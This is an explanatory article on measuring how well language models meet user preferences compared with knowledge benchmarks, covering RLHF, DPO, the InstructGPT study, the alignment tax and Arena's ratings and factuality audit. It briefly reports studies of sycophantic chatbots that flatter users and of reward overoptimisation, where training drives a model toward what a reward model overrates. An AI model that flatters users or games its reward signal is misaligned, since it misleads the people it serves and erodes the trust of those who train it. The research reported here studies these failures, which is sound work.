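# Evaluating whether AI systems meet user preferences, beyond knowledge benchmarks

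## What knowledge benchmarks and user preferences measure

Preference evaluation measures how well an AI system's responses match what its users want. Knowledge benchmarks, an older practice, measure how often a system answers correctly. Both apply mainly to large language models, programs that learn to continue text from huge collections of writing and that companies then train further to act as assistants. Developers use both to compare versions and decide what to train next, but the results can conflict. Raters preferred OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT to its predecessor, though it was less accurate on some public benchmarks. On Arena, a public site where people compare responses from two anonymous models, visitors sometimes vote for the wrong answer.

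### Questions with a key and questions without one

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. A program or a marker checks the model's answers against the key, and the score is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses four benchmarks, including GAIA and MT-Bench. GAIA is a knowledge benchmark in which an assistant searches the web to answer factual questions, and each answer is right or wrong. For MT-Bench, which has no answer key, Kher and colleagues took 80 prompts and recorded which of two models gave the preferred response.

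User preference is what a person using the system wants from a response, as shown by a choice, a rating or a statement. It is usually measured by pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Nobody can write an answer key in advance, because the better response depends on the user, the task and the setting. Much of what people ask has no correct answer anyway. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examined 50 conversations from PRISM, a dataset built on a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries, and found only 12 responses with factual claims. Most of the exchanges concerned recommendations (cities to visit, recipes), feelings, or general questions about politics and morals.

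Suppose a parent asks why it is warmer in summer, and wants to explain it to a six-year-old. Four answers come back:

- Answer A: the Earth leans to one side, and in summer our half leans towards the Sun, so the days are longer and the sunshine stronger. This is correct and suits the parent.
- Answer B: a page on the 23.4-degree tilt of the Earth's axis and the energy that reaches each square metre of ground. This is correct and does not suit the parent.
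- Answer C: the Earth moves closer to the Sun in summer, and you get warmer when you sit closer to a fire. The tone and length suit the parent, but the answer is incorrect (the Earth is nearest the Sun in early January).
- Answer D: a page on the shape of the Earth's orbit that gives the same false cause. This is incorrect and does not suit the parent.

| Pair | Accuracy favours | A parent who misses the error favours | A parent who knows the answer favours |
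|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | neither | A | A |
| A and C | A | neither | A |
| A and D | A | A | A |
| B and C | B | C | probably B |
| B and D | B | neither | B |
| C and D | neither | C | probably neither |

Accuracy separates four of the six pairs. The preference of the parent who misses the error also separates four, but not the same four, and the two measures rank B and C in opposite orders. If the parent were revising for a physics exam, they would prefer B to A, but the answer key would not change.

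Some real users resemble the parent in the third column. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 12 factual responses and found at least one error in nine of them. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and mistook the correct replies for propaganda. The sample is far too small to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that a user's vote can't be treated as a fact-check.

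### Four targets

"What people want" can mean at least four things: what users say they want, what they choose, what they would choose on reflection, and what benefits them. This division follows *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which distinguishes six possible goals for an AI system: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel uses "values" to mean what the system morally ought to do, which involves more than any one user. Because the four meanings differ in practice, an evaluation has to choose which one to measure.

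People's statements about what they want are the easiest evidence of preferences to collect. Respondents to the PRISM survey described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. By Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's count, 49% asked for truthfulness, and less than a quarter asked for any other single value. But some of those who asked for truth wanted sourced claims, some wanted expert consensus, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. People also attach conditions, such as that a model should never sound human unless someone asks it to.

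People also don't always report accurately what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of email scenarios and asked which reply they would rather have AI draft. Across 750 choices, the effort of writing the email predicted which one people chose (a correlation of 0.597), and urgency did not predict it at all. Yet participants afterwards ranked urgency first. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong, because the average ranks were nearly tied (2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort) and the correlations are based on 16 scenarios. The data do support a weaker conclusion, that participants' rankings barely reflected how much more effort mattered than urgency.

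Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found a similar but smaller gap. Their 267 subjects chose between lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given only a subject's past choices predicted 74% of that subject's later choices, against 71% for an agent given only the instructions. The gap seems to arise because subjects had difficulty putting their preferences into words, since instructions that an AI wrote did about as well as the choices. For a quarter of the subjects, though, their own instructions worked better than their choices.

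Choices are also an imperfect measure, because clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect their values, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out. Gabriel adds that people choose things that harm them, that some preferences are about controlling or hurting others, and that people who have had little come to want less.

The third target, choice on reflection, is meant to correct this by measuring what people would want if they were informed and reasoning well. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured it directly by having 200 people shop with a chatbot's help for products whose features they could not see. Some used a chatbot that the researchers had trained on judgements made at the end of the conversation, before the outcome was known. These shoppers rated it 3.74 out of 5 immediately after the conversation, but 2.65 once they learned whether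 the product met their requirement. Their regret rate, based on whether they kept or returned the item, was 0.64. A second chatbot, trained on judgements that took simulated outcomes into account, scored 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterwards. The immediate ratings alone would not have shown the difference between the two chatbots.

Most evaluations cannot show what happens even five minutes after an exchange. People also have to notice that something went wrong before they can regret it. In the Claude conversations studied in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), some users sent partners or relatives messages that the model had drafted and regretted it at once, whereas most of those who had acted on false beliefs that the model had endorsed went on believing them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interacting with a system partly forms people's preferences, so a system may have shaped the wishes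 of the users it satisfies.

Benefit is the fourth target. The shopping study scored it as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. The first chatbot's users averaged −0.16, so they would have done better to buy nothing, and the second's averaged 0.43. Personal advice has no such formula. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked with a sycophantic chatbot (one that agrees with and flatters its user), a neutral one and a challenging one, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. In a separate three-week study, people who used the sycophantic version reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral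 version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, but the less satisfied group had used the kind of chatbot that most people chose in the other experiment.

The objection to targeting benefit is that someone other than the user has to decide what is good for them. Gabriel thinks people disagree about this less than it seems, since most accept health, security, education and social relationships as parts of a good life. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a middle position, that preferences are evidence about a person's values and reasons but should not be the final target. This seems right for evaluation, since a vote is good evidence about which joke is funnier but poor evidence about which medical advice is safer.

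### From comparisons to ratings

The simplest summary of pairwise comparisons is the win rate, the share that one model wins against another, with ties usually counting as half. A model with 55 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses has a win rate of 60%. With many models this stops being enough, because some will have met stronger opponents than others. The Bradley-Terry model solves the problem by giving each model i a single rating r_i, such that

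P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r_i − r_j)/400))

An analyst fits the ratings by finding the values that make the observed results most probable. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning. For a 100-point lead, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so the leader should win about 64% of comparisons. This rises to 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead. Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction, because only the differences between ratings matter. The divisor of 400 is a convention from chess.

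The formula places all models on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also cannot show which users preferred which model. A win rate of 64% may mean that everyone slightly prefers one model, or that 64% of people always prefer it and 36% never do. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale stress that a comparison records neither the reason for a preference nor its strength.

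### Training on preferences

Developers also use comparisons to train models. After its first training, a language model imitates text, which is a different goal from helping a user. To make the model more helpful, companies usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate examples of good responses. Preference training comes next. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

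First, the model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and people mark which they prefer. The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, but compares responses instead of models and uses a different scale: P(first beats second) = 1/(1 + e^(−(R_1 − R_2))), where R_1 and R_2 are the two responses' scores. If people preferred the first response, training pushes R_1 up relative to R_2. A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred.

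In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left alone, this would drive the model towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Chaudhari and colleagues explain why that is a danger: the feedback covers a tiny part of all possible text, so the reward model can assign wrong scores to inputs unlike those it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and the quantity to maximise becomes

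average reward − β × KL divergence

KL divergence measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the starting model's. For each response the trained model writes, the response's probability under the trained model is divided by its probability under the starting model, and the KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero when the models are identical and grows as the trained model favours responses that the starting model would rarely have written. The weight β controls how strongly training penalises this divergence. With a low β, the score can keep rising while real preference falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

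Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. The best possible solution to the penalised goal above multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(R/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The difference in reward between two responses therefore equals β times the difference in their log probability ratios, where each ratio is the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula removes R, so the developer can train on the comparisons directly, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The starting model still serves as the reference point. Liang and colleagues trained chatbots both ways, and their 200 shoppers used the ones trained with DPO.

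### Validity, reliability and distribution shift

A test is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, warns that when validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives two checks from the social sciences. Different tests of the same quality should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different qualities should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). If a "helpfulness" rating rises and falls with response length across every model, it probably measures length.

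A test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated. A rule that always prefers the longer response is perfectly reliable but invalid as a test of helpfulness. Language models make tests less reliable because the same prompt can produce different responses on different runs, so Kher and colleagues use several runs to estimate each prompt's probability of success. If a prompt succeeds in 7 of 10 runs, and every probability was considered equally likely beforehand, their method gives a 95% range of roughly 39% to 89%. Human judgments also vary. When two researchers independently sorted the same sample of PRISM statements by the values expressed, their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

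A developer may learn little about how a model performs in other conditions, even from a valid and reliable test. Distribution shift is a difference between training conditions and those of testing or use, and generalisation is the extent to which a gain persists despite that difference. Sometimes the prompts differ, as when Liang and colleagues trained their models only on shopping conversations and then tested them on general questions about facts and privacy. The users can also differ. PRISM respondents with a graduate degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness, so a model that suits them may seem curt to others.

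Responses shift during training when, for example, a reward model that learned from short, plain answers has to score the long, elaborate ones that a later version of the system writes. Judges shift when training and testing use different kinds of raters. The shopping chatbots learned from the verdicts of a language model standing in for people, but human shoppers judged them in the test. The fifth kind of shift happens over time. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it as the weeks passed, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. A rating from the first day would have missed this change.

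## InstructGPT: preferred by raters, weaker on some public benchmarks

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) measured human preference and benchmark accuracy on the same models. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next word of internet text, and trained it further on human feedback to produce InstructGPT. The experiment is old, and GPT-3 had no preference training, so the size of raters' preference for InstructGPT is a poor guide to how much today's models would improve with such training. The experiment is still useful because it compared the two measures directly and checked whether new raters also preferred InstructGPT.

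### Prompts, raters and training

OpenAI's customers had typed most of the prompts into a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified them that it could use their data for training. Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts per user and split the data by user, so no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test data. More than 96% of the data was in English. Because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, contractors wrote the earliest prompts.

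About 40 contractors, hired through the firms Upwork and Scale AI, supplied the feedback. They had passed a screening test of how often they agreed with the researchers and how well they handled sensitive material. Training followed the standard sequence:

1. For about 13,000 prompts, contractors wrote example responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning).
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them all together the reward model overfitted, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt as a unit.
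3. For reinforcement learning with PPO, the researchers used about 31,000 customer prompts and a weight β of 0.02 on the KL penalty.

The researchers produced models in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

The contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that the people who evaluate a model may differ from those who trained its reward model, so the model has to satisfy a new reward function. In this experiment, the instructions changed even where the people stayed the same, so the evaluation did not just repeat the training target.

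### What customers asked for

Contractors sorted the customer prompts in the reward model's data into ten types.

| Type of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Generating text, such as stories, adverts and emails | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarisation | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering, from a supplied text or options | 2.6% |
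| Extracting information from a text | 1.9% |

Public benchmarks of the time consisted largely of classification and question answering, because a program can score those tasks. In the InstructGPT data, they make up about 18% of requests, while generation and brainstorming make up about 57%. An answer key couldn't cover even all of that 18%, since the paper's examples of open questions include "Who was the best human who ever lived?"

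### Which responses raters preferred

Contractors preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points). GPT-3 was a weak baseline, though, because it often continued a prompt instead of following it. When the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote more requests for stories. They therefore also tested GPT-3 with a prefix of examples showing how to follow instructions. Two of them each spent an hour writing candidate prefixes, and they kept the one the reward model scored highest. InstructGPT still won 71% of comparisons (±4 points), but the prefix reduced its lead from about 300 points to about 155 on the 400-point scale introduced earlier.

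Contractors also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. The small model attempted what the customer had asked for, but it scored much lower on public benchmarks, making this the experiment's clearest case of raters preferring the less accurate model. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the small InstructGPT scored 55% and the large GPT-3 scored 78%. On SQuAD, in which a model answers questions about a paragraph, they scored 45 and 64 out of 100.

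The test prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for an earlier version of it. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results changed little, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. InstructGPT's advantage also went beyond tone. On tasks where a response should use only the information supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

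Any training on instructions might have pleased the raters as much. To test this, the researchers trained two more copies of the 175B GPT-3, one on FLAN and one on T0, with about a million examples each. FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks, such as classification and reading comprehension, with a written instruction added to each task. To give each copy a fair chance, the researchers kept the version that scored highest with the reward model. That score leveled off after about 400,000 examples, so longer training would probably not have helped.

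Contractors preferred InstructGPT to FLAN 78% of the time and to T0 79% (both ±4). They also preferred a GPT-3 trained only to imitate contractors' example responses to about 13,000 prompts of the kind customers sent or might send. Against that model, FLAN won 29.8% of comparisons and T0 won 26.8%, although they had been trained on a million examples of public tasks. Ouyang and colleagues say this is because public datasets tend to contain tasks that are easy to mark, and their inputs are less varied than what customers type. They add that the best training would combine both kinds of data.

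These results also show a weakness of giving each model a single rating. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against the imitation-only model. If the Bradley-Terry formula held exactly, that figure and the two above would imply that InstructGPT beats the FLAN model about 87% of the time and the T0 model about 88%. The win rates in direct comparisons were roughly nine points lower, and they are better evidence because they require no assumption about how to combine results against a third model.

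More recent evidence suggests that benchmark scores are still a poor guide to preference. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) compares rankings of models by benchmark score with rankings by four preference judges. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the benchmarks ranked pairs of models in the same order as the judges between 48% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The judges were reward models, so this is only indirect evidence about people's preferences.

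### Benchmark losses and the alignment tax

The table gives the scores of the 175B models on four public benchmarks. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic using information in a paragraph, and the translation test is from French to English. "With examples" means the prompt included a few solved cases. The fourth column gives the scores of a version of the model trained without the repair described below.

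| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | Preference training without repair | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
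| Translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Translation, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax, meaning that training a model to behave as people want makes it worse at some tasks people may care about. They worry that a high tax would give developers a reason to use models without such training. Reinforcement learning added little computation; for the largest model, it took less than 2% of the amount used to train GPT-3.

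Differences in answer style may explain part of the loss. SQuAD and DROP use the F1 score, which rewards words that match the answer key and penalizes extra words. If the key is "25 to 44" and a model answers "people aged 25 to 44", the answer is correct but scores only 0.75 because two of its five words are not in the key. The DROP results for the supervised fine-tuned model fit this explanation. It scored far below GPT-3 when it had no examples to copy and level with GPT-3 when it had some, which suggests that it could do the task but, without examples, did not give answers in the form the test expected.

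Preference training without the repair harmed more than the model's style. Even with examples in the prompt, the model lost 7.5 points on DROP and almost 18 on SQuAD. It also lost about four points on HellaSwag, where it only chooses among given endings, so wordiness cannot affect the score.

The repair was to mix the original kind of training back in. During reinforcement learning, the model also practised predicting passages from the text that GPT-3 had learned from, and the quantity to maximise became

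average reward − β × KL divergence + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

With γ at zero, this is the ordinary objective. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every response the model wrote. If a change earns more reward but makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, the loss on the last term now offsets the gain on the first. Contractors' preferences hardly changed, while most of the benchmark losses shrank. The HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's, and the SQuAD score recovered fully when the prompt contained examples. Translation scores stayed about three to five points below GPT-3's, and the DROP score without examples barely recovered.

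The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty, which keeps a model closer to its starting point. On the 1.3B model, they raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The reward dropped sharply, and scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover. The recovery was probably incomplete because the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts rarely require.

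Accuracy generally rose on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Human evaluators found that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though the 1.3B version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Preference training therefore raised some kinds of accuracy and lowered others, which an average over all the benchmarks would have hidden.

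### Raters who supplied no training data

Raters might have preferred InstructGPT because it had learned the tastes of the 40 contractors whose judgements were used to train it. To check, Ouyang and colleagues hired other contractors from the same firms without screening them and used none of their judgements in training. These held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors.

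The researchers also tested the reward model separately by dividing the contractors into five groups, training a reward model on comparisons from four, and testing it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The reward model predicted the preferred response 72.4% of the time on new comparisons by raters in its training data, and 69.6% of the time for raters outside it. Guessing would give 50%, so its margin over guessing was about seven-eighths as large for the unfamiliar raters.

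The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the held-out raters 77.3% of the time. The reward model thus predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have. Most comparisons in the training data were each judged by only one person, so the data cannot show which disagreements came from carelessness and which from lasting differences in taste.

Both checks used different individual raters but changed little else. The new raters came from the same firms and did the same paid job on the same kind of prompt. Of the 19 contractors who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. The checks don't show whether the gain would hold for people with other backgrounds, for customers, or for anyone after weeks of use. They also don't test new kinds of task. The paper gives a few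 hand-picked examples in other languages and in code, including a request in Swedish that InstructGPT answered mostly in English.

### Hired raters and real users

The rankings may not reflect what users prefer, because none of the contractors were users. They read a stranger's prompt, guessed what the stranger wanted, and ranked the responses according to several pages of instructions. In borderline cases, contractors were instructed to consider which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant, but they could not see where the customer would use the text. They marked 7.9% of prompts in the test data as having unclear intent.

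Instructions to contractors can also lead a model to give answers users don't want. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT said the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. A user asking this question would probably have preferred a direct answer.

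The researchers accept most of the objection. They write that they trained the model on their contractors' preferences, that their own instructions shaped those preferences, and that OpenAI's customers do not represent everyone who uses or is affected by language models. Many of the customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's employees. A customer may also want something that its own users do not, such as a chatbot that keeps them online longer. The researchers claim only that the method can fit a model to a particular group of people for a particular application, not that they chose the right group.

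This answer is convincing, but it leaves the customers' own preference as an inference. The inference is reasonable because contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons. Suppose customers had agreed with contractors only as often as contractors agreed with one another, about 73% of the time, and that the disagreements favoured neither model. Customers would still have preferred InstructGPT in about 66% of comparisons (0.85 × 0.73 + 0.15 × 0.27). The estimate would be wrong if the disagreements favoured one model, as they would if many customers disliked hedging that contractors rewarded. Checking for this would require ratings from the customers.

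### Preference training and benchmark scores since 2022

The alignment tax persists, but recent measurements of it vary widely. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with DPO on different portions of a human preference dataset. Some portions barely lowered its scores on benchmarks of general abilities and others lowered them by more than a point and a half, while its preference accuracy rose by roughly two to four points. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out response pairs in which the model gives a higher probability to the response people preferred. It does not measure whether people liked the responses the model itself wrote, which is what InstructGPT's raters judged.

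*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a method with a setting for how strongly a model follows a reward signal. When the researchers raised it from 0 to 2.0 on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.2% to 65.5%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by two points, and TruthfulQA rose by almost five. The researchers describe the overall decline as slight, which does not fit the 17-point drop on GSM8K. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same change lowered the GSM8K score by two points and left MMLU almost unchanged, so the loss depends on the starting model as well as on the training.

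Preference training can also raise benchmark scores. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, compared two ways of training a model on pairs of responses prepared for DPO. Training the model to imitate the better response in each pair made it worse on every evaluation task, while DPO on the same pairs improved it. The improved model was also a better starting point for later reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These experiments mostly used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger commercial systems.

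The choice of training pairs seems to explain part of the variation. Kim and colleagues sorted preference pairs by how strongly the starting model already favoured one of the two responses, and trained on each portion separately. Training on the portion with the weakest prior preference raised preference accuracy by 3.33 points and lowered the benchmark average by 0.08. Another portion, where the starting model favoured one response more strongly, brought the same gain in accuracy but lowered the benchmark average by 0.84 points. Pairs of similar length raised preference accuracy by 3.20 points and lowered the benchmark average by 0.38, while one of the portions with larger length differences raised accuracy by only 2.26 points and lowered the average by 1.77. When one response is much longer than the other, DPO can meet much of its objective by changing the probability of long responses,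 which moves the model away from its starting point without teaching it much about what people preferred.

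## Arena's factuality audit: do people vote for the correct answer?

Visitors to Arena, a public website for comparing language models, write their own prompts, so each vote comes from the person who wanted the answer. The contractors who rated InstructGPT, by contrast, judged responses to other people's prompts. In July 2026 the company behind Arena began checking the factual claims in the site's responses, and found only a weak correlation across models between user preference and factual accuracy. An earlier study had found that benchmark accuracy predicts human preference well. Both findings can hold, because such correlations depend heavily on which models a study compares.

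### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Researchers at UC Berkeley opened the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. By June 2026 it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected more than 82 million votes.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where visitors compare responses from two unnamed models. A visitor types any prompt, sees both responses, and then votes for one, calls a tie, marks both as bad, or keeps chatting until one model seems better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and the researchers filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker. Voters get no instructions about what makes a response good, so a vote reflects whatever mattered to that person, which may or may not include accuracy.

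A Bradley-Terry model then turns the votes into one rating per model. The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, mainly those whose results are still uncertain, so the researchers weight the votes to keep these pairs from dominating. They also calculate a 95% interval around each rating with the "sandwich" estimator, which works in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry formula is only roughly right. The interval reflects random variation in the votes, but the ratings may still fail to predict the result between two particular models, as the InstructGPT comparisons showed.

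Arena's voters are not a random sample of users. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts were about programming or AI. Critics also dispute the ranking's fairness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that companies with more models on the site tend to score higher.

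### The votes needed to separate two models

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model is better than an old one, and the new model's true win rate is 52%. The developer can make two mistakes. One is to see a difference between models that are equal, which happens 5% of the time at the usual significance level. The other is to miss a real difference, which happens 20% of the time if the test has 80% power. The number of decisive votes needed (votes that are not ties) is

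n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48))² / (0.52 − 0.50)² ≈ 4,900

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The first square root is the standard deviation of a single vote when the models are equal, and the second is the standard deviation when the true win rate is 52%. Because the formula squares the difference in win rates, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. Detecting a win rate of 55% takes about 780 decisive votes, while detecting one of 51% takes about 19,600.

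In practice the developer needs more votes, because 27.5% of those in Jung and colleagues' data were ties or "both bad". At that rate, 4,900 decisive votes would take about 6,800 in all. The formula also assumes that the two models are compared directly. If each is compared with a range of other models instead, both ratings contain error, and each model needs roughly twice as many decisive votes. The formula also treats votes as independent, but votes in the same session reflect one person's taste. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 70% of votes are the first in their session, but one session had 118 votes.

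On the 400-point scale, a 52% win rate corresponds to a 14-point lead, and many leading models are closer than that. In Arena's text ranking for 12–18 October 2026, published by the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1525 ± 9 from 4,892 votes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 1507 ± 8 from 6,272 votes. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(9² + 8²), or about 12 points, so the 18-point lead is probably real, but it corresponds to an expected win rate of only 52.6%.

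Claude Opus 4.6 came third, with a score of 1504 ± 3 from 79,415 votes. It trails Opus 5.5 by three points, which is well within the margin of error, and confirming a gap that small would take about 105,000 decisive votes between the two. New models start with few votes, so since July 2026 Arena has also published automated scores, called AutoEval, to use until human votes accumulate.

### Style control

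A model can win votes with long, well-formatted responses. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced a correction for this in August 2024, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They add the style of the two responses to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(left wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_left − β_right + γ × z)))

Here β is a model's strength, z is the difference in style between the two responses, and γ measures how much voters respond to that difference. For length, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length. Responses of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) give a z of 0.02, while responses of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The formula has similar terms for the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. An analyst estimates all the β and γ values together from the votes.

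Suppose two models are equally strong, but one always writes twice as much, giving it a z of 0.33. If γ were 0.6, the longer model would win 55% of votes. An ordinary rating would put it 35 points ahead, whereas style control would attribute all of that lead to length. The calculation can separate the effect of length from that of strength because response lengths vary between prompts, so z varies even for the same pair of models.

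After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had the largest effect, and formatting mattered much less. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the correction.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on observed votes, not on experiments that vary style. On a reasoning question, a step-by-step explanation may make a response both longer and better, so correcting for style would remove credit for some real quality as well as for padding. Style control also doesn't measure whether a response is true. A short, plain response with a serious error gains from style control if voters didn't notice the error.

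### The factuality audit, step by step

*Factuality in the Arena* (July 2026) describes a more direct check, which Arena runs on battles, its term for comparisons of two responses.

1. Arena draws a random sample of battles.
2. It splits each response into separate claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to verify on the web. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies. An opinion about the president's performance does not, and neither does a detail about a fictional character.
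3. AI agents with access to web search estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena then adjusts these probabilities against a set of claims whose truth it has already established, so that about 80% of the claims rated at 0.8 should be true.
4. Arena averages the probabilities within each response and converts the gap between the two averages into a result between 0 and 1.
5. It fits one rating per model to the votes and the factuality results together.

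The result in the fourth step is

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p_A − p_B)/τ))

where p_A and p_B are the two averages and τ, the temperature, sets how quickly a gap becomes a clear win. Suppose both responses make five claims. The probabilities for A are 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.90. Those for B are the same except that the last is 0.3, so they average 0.80. With a temperature of 0.05, A scores 0.88 and B scores 0.12, which is close to a full win for A on the strength of one doubtful claim. Arena chooses the temperature so that factuality results vary as much as human votes do. Since most votes are outright wins or losses, the temperature has to be low enough to turn moderate gaps into nearly complete wins.

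For the fifth step, Arena minimises

(1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on factuality results

plus a small penalty that keeps ratings from becoming extreme. Each loss measures how badly the ratings predict that kind of result, and w is the factuality weight, 25% by default. At 0% the ranking reflects votes alone and at 100% it reflects factuality alone.

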